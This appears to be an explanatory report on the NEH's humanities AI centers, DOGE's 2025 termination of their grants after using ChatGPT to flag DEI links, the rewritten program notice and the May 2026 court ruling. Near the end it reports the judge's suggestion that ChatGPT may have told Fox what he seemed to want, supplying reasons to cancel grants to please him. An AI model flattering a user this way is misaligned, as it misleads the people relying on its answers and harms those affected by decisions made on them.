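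The NEH had publicly called its initiative a response to Biden's order, so this review might have ended it, but the threat to the initiative's grants came from a different review. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) traced the April 2025 terminations to a review that followed three other orders, none of them about AI. Two targeted diversity programs and "gender ideology", and the third told agencies to cut grants in consultation with DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting body.

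### How DOGE chose the grants

NEH staff began by rating grants made since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "not applicable" by how much they involved diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice or gender ideology. On March 12, two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, first met the agency's leaders. Neither had experience with grants or the humanities. Lowe had left by then, and Michael McDonald, the NEH's general counsel, was acting chairman. McDonald later testified that the aim was to "start afresh" with "a clean slate".

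Fox had already searched grant descriptions for words such as "indigenous", "tribal" and "equality". He then gave ChatGPT the descriptions of the grants that NEH staff had rated "not applicable" and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He requested a yes or no and an explanation in under 120 characters. The American Council of Learned Societies, which later sued over the terminations, says Fox submitted 1,162 descriptions this way (ACLS, 2026). He did not define DEI, and neither he nor Cavanaugh read any of the applications.

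ChatGPT's answers were often strange. In the American Historical Association's *Exhibit 21* (2026), one of the court documents that the plaintiffs released, it connected a flood-damaged museum in Roswell with DEI because the grant would support an intern. It also answered "yes" for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. The prompt asked whether each project related "at all" to DEI without defining the term, which made a "yes" very easy to give.

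On April 1 McDonald asked DOGE to spare projects whose stated rationale showed no connection to DEI, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the request. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, many of them for editions of the papers of presidents and other famous people.

### What happened to the five centers

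The University of Oklahoma's center is the best-documented case. Its director, Hunter Heyck, learned of the termination from an April 2 letter from the NEH to a university grants coordinator. According to the student newspaper OU Daily, the NEH wrote that it was "repurposing its funding allocations in a new direction" to further the president's agenda. The newspaper found the same language in the letters for three other Oklahoma projects, including one on the Coptic language, so the stated reason was not specific to the center's work on AI.

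The court reproduced one version of the letter, which also said that grantees' projects materially failed to comply with the terms of the grant. If Oklahoma's letter included this charge, it was odd because the center was not due to open until July.

Heyck told the newspaper that the center had lost three annual conferences on AI and society, the first planned for October 2025. These were the core of the project. Because the center had not opened, the termination stopped the work before it produced anything.

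At the University of Richmond, Lauren Tilton received a similar letter after two years of preparation. In Michigan Public's *Where did U.S. humanities grants go?*, a report first produced by NPR, Tilton said that the participating colleges would go ahead more slowly and look for private money. Tilton also argued that the center would have furthered Trump's agenda, since he had issued his own orders on AI.

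The American Historical Association's *Exhibit 32* (2026), a spreadsheet of grants to keep and to cancel, labels Richmond's grant "TERM". The released version hides some columns and shows no DEI rating or other reason for that entry. A grant did not need a DEI label to be cancelled. Adam Wolfson, a senior NEH official, testified that Fox and Cavanaugh also wanted to cancel grants that didn't fit the new administration's priorities.

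The evidence about the centers at Davis, Bard and North Carolina State is less direct. None is among the 29 grants on the spreadsheet's "to keep" list, and DOGE spared so few Biden-era grants that it very probably canceled all three. Bard's project was at particular risk because its subject was Indigenous protocols for AI, and "indigenous" was one of Fox's search terms.

DOGE also canceled AI research outside the centers program. The American Historical Association's *Exhibit 39* (2026) lists a $250,000 grant to Rutgers University for an international network studying how generative AI imitates human language and art. The grant began in October 2023, the month the NEH announced the initiative, and the spreadsheet shows the full amount as unspent.

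### The rewritten notice of July 2025

On July 8, three months after the terminations, the NEH invited applications for another round of AI centers. The program description follows the NEH's September 2024 version, often sentence by sentence, with some changes.

| Subject | September 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Required research focus | The "ethical, legal, or societal implications of AI" | The "social and cultural aspects of AI", and how this knowledge can advance the nation's "leadership position in AI" |
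| Topics of particular interest | Risks to "truth, trust, and democracy"; safety and security; privacy, civil rights and civil liberties | Economic competitiveness, national security, civil rights, civil liberties, privacy and "human flourishing" |
| Further encouragement | "equity, privacy, and civil-rights topics" | None |
| What AI will affect | Civil rights and liberties, safety and security, "democratic values" | Civil rights and liberties, safety and security, "human flourishing" |
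| Policy cited | Strategy 3 of the 2023 strategic plan | None |
| International work | US scholars must "contribute significantly" | US scholars must "oversee and set the agenda" |
| AI literacy | Programming from kindergarten through university | The same |
| Expected funding | About $2.5 million for five centers | The same |

The new list of topics includes all three goals of Trump's AI policy. In 2023, the NEH had similarly taken its justification and some of its wording from the Biden White House's research plan. The rules on what a center had to set up and produce stayed much the same, so the agency seems to have updated the political case for the program with each administration while leaving the program itself mostly alone.

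The change in the required focus probably matters most. An applicant could ignore a list of preferred topics, but under the notice applicants "must" propose research bearing on American leadership in AI. A philosopher studying privacy could still apply and argue that a country leads partly by building systems people trust. A scholar who expected to conclude that some systems should not exist would have a harder time meeting the requirement.

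The new description also leaves out the initiative's name, although it still encourages centers to promote "humanities perspectives on AI". The omission is weak evidence of hostility to the initiative, because the NEH removed the whole section on its areas of interest, including the entries for its other initiatives.

### The second and third competitions

Scholars had applied to the second competition by December 11, 2024, under the older notice and before Trump took office. The NEH nevertheless made the awards on schedule. NEH's *Grant Awards and Offers, August 2025* (2025) lists five new centers:

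| Institution | Subject | Outright funds | Matching offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgetown University | AI and the individual's experience of democratic life | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| University of Notre Dame | Virtue ethics in the design and use of generative AI | $500,000 | None |
| University of Cincinnati | Explainability, ethics and trust in AI | $498,430 | None |
| Baylor College of Medicine, with Rice University | Trustworthy AI tools for health care | $499,495 | $249,642 |
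| University of Wisconsin-Madison | AI and uncertainty | $499,563 | $220,000 |

The awards and offers come to about $3.2 million, half a million more than the NEH had promised the first five centers. Within five months, the agency's grantees lost at least two AI centers, and probably five, and the agency then agreed to fund five more of the same kind. McDonald's "clean slate" explains this better than an objection to humanities research on AI would, since only the first centers held grants from the Biden years.

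The list also suggests that the July wording was a poor guide to what the agency would fund. Georgetown's center focuses on democracy, a theme the NEH had just removed from the notice. Reviewers may have judged the application under the earlier rules, but the acting chairman could still have rejected it.

Other awards in the list continued the initiative's work, but not under its name. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, received $199,738 for a journal issue on generative AI and human connection in health care. The University of San Diego received $50,000 for a conference on how AI could help disabled people. Both grants came through Collaborative Research, one of the initiative's original eight programs. The University of California, Berkeley, received $198,512 for a summer institute on self-knowledge in humans and artificial systems.

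The third competition, which had the rewritten notice, ended before its October 1, 2025, deadline. The NEH suspended the deadline on August 26, according to the University of Arizona's *2027 National Digital Newspaper Program*, a page that tracks several grant competitions. The university had already chosen a team to resubmit an earlier proposal. The NEH listing on Grants.gov gives August 27 as the closing date, five weeks early, and still showed the competition as closed when the agency last updated it in May 2026.

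The timing suggests that the agency's reorganization led to the suspension, though the NEH did not give this as the reason. On August 20 the NEH (2025) announced that it was merging seven grantmaking offices into four divisions, after cutting two-thirds of its workforce in June. The staff cuts alone can't explain the suspension, because the agency issued the funding notice after making them. Money is another possible reason, since the NEH had warned in the notice that the awards depended on what Congress appropriated for 2026. The agency's priorities had also shifted. When it announced the reorganization, it promoted grants for the country's 250th anniversary and for statues of notable Americans, and did not mention AI.

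### The ruling of May 2026

ACLS, the American Historical Association and the Modern Language Association (MLA) sued on May 1, 2025. The MLA was connected to the initiative because the NEH had supported its meeting on AI and language. The Authors Guild and several grantees filed a second suit on May 12, and the court joined the two cases. In a preliminary ruling that year, the court stayed the grant terminations and barred the government from committing the money elsewhere, but a year later the grantees still did not have their grants. The court also dismissed the claims about closed programs and staff cuts, leaving only those about grants already awarded.

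DOGE's use of ChatGPT became known only after a dispute over evidence. The government first produced 27 documents as the full record of its decision. The court found this inadequate and ordered more. The government then handed over about 3,700 documents, which were the first to show how DOGE had picked the grants.

Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs on May 7, 2026, on three grounds:

- The terminations violated the First Amendment, because officials had selected grants for the viewpoints they associated with them.
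- They violated the equal protection guarantee of the Fifth Amendment. The Authors Guild had argued that officials used criteria tied to race and gender.
- DOGE had no legal authority to choose or terminate NEH grants. Congress gave decisions about grants to the agency's chair, and the law provides for ending an award when the recipient has substantially failed to meet its purposes or criteria.

The government maintained that McDonald had made the final decisions. His April 1 email was strong evidence against this, as was his testimony that DOGE had sent the letters and typed his signature. Bobley, by then the NEH's chief information officer, had also told one grantee that "DOGE did indeed cancel your award".

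Collins (2026), in *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*, reported for the Associated Press that government lawyers also defended the cuts as lawfully carrying out the president's directives and reducing discretionary spending. They argued that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for any sorting of grants by viewpoint. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" and that using it did not excuse the government. This seems right even apart from the law, because Fox wrote the question, left its key term undefined and decided what to do with the answers.

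McMahon also suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them to please him. Language models do sometimes tell users what they seem to want to hear, but the judge offered this as a likely explanation, and the ruling did not depend on it. The legal issue was that officials had acted on the labels, whether or not the labels were accurate.

The ruling covers the whole group of more than 1,400 terminated grants, so Oklahoma and Richmond benefit even though they did not sue. McMahon ordered the government to rescind the termination notices and barred it from ending the grants again on similar grounds. She did not order immediate payment, and she left the NEH free to administer the grants under their ordinary terms.

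### Reinstatement and the initiative's present status

The NEH published its procedure for reinstating grants on June 17, 2026, in *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for Reinstated Awards* (2026). Times Higher Education reported the offers by the end of the month in *NEH offers to reinstate grants after losing court battle* (2026). To have a grant reinstated, a university must submit a form showing that it still wants to do the project and has the people to do it, answer any questions, and wait for a revised award notice. The NEH asked for the form within 30 days but accepted it until November 30, 2026. It warned that processing could take several months because it had few staff.

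If a university did not reply by that date, the NEH may close the award and treat April 4, 2025 as its last day. The grants to the centers at Oklahoma, Richmond and North Carolina State would then have ended before they were due to begin.

If a reinstated grant had more than a year remaining, the NEH extends it by the length of the interruption plus three months for restarting. Under the agency's written rule, the extension runs from the date of reinstatement, but in its worked example the extension runs from the original end date. Richmond's 36-month grant was to run until July 2028. If the NEH reinstated it at the end of August 2026, the extension would be 19 months. The grant would then end in March 2028 under the written rule, earlier than first planned, or in February 2030 under the method in the example. The agency presumably intends the method in the example, since the extension is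 meant to replace lost time.

The NEH will reimburse eligible costs from the period when the grant was terminated, although it will not add money to make up for the disruption. Universities may adjust staff, schedules and methods, but the NEH could deny reinstatement if they largely abandon the original activities. This could be a problem for research on AI, because the first centers wrote their plans for a deadline in February 2024, and some of what they proposed to study will have changed by the time they can start.

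The agency's instructions do not list the grantees that have accepted, so they do not show which of the five centers have resumed. Some teams may have changed their plans since April 2025 because they found private funding, took new jobs or lost interest.

Just after the ruling, it was unclear whether the government would appeal, but the NEH said in June that it was reinstating grants to comply with the order. According to ACLS (2026), the scholarly societies are pursuing their own appeal, asking a higher court to revive their claims about closed offices and programs. Oral argument was scheduled for May 29, 2026. That case could affect whether the NEH has the staff and programs to run such competitions again, which the May ruling does not address. ACLS also noted that McDonald, who had signed off as acting chairman while telling DOGE that the decision was DOGE's to make, had recently been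 the president's nominee to lead the agency permanently.
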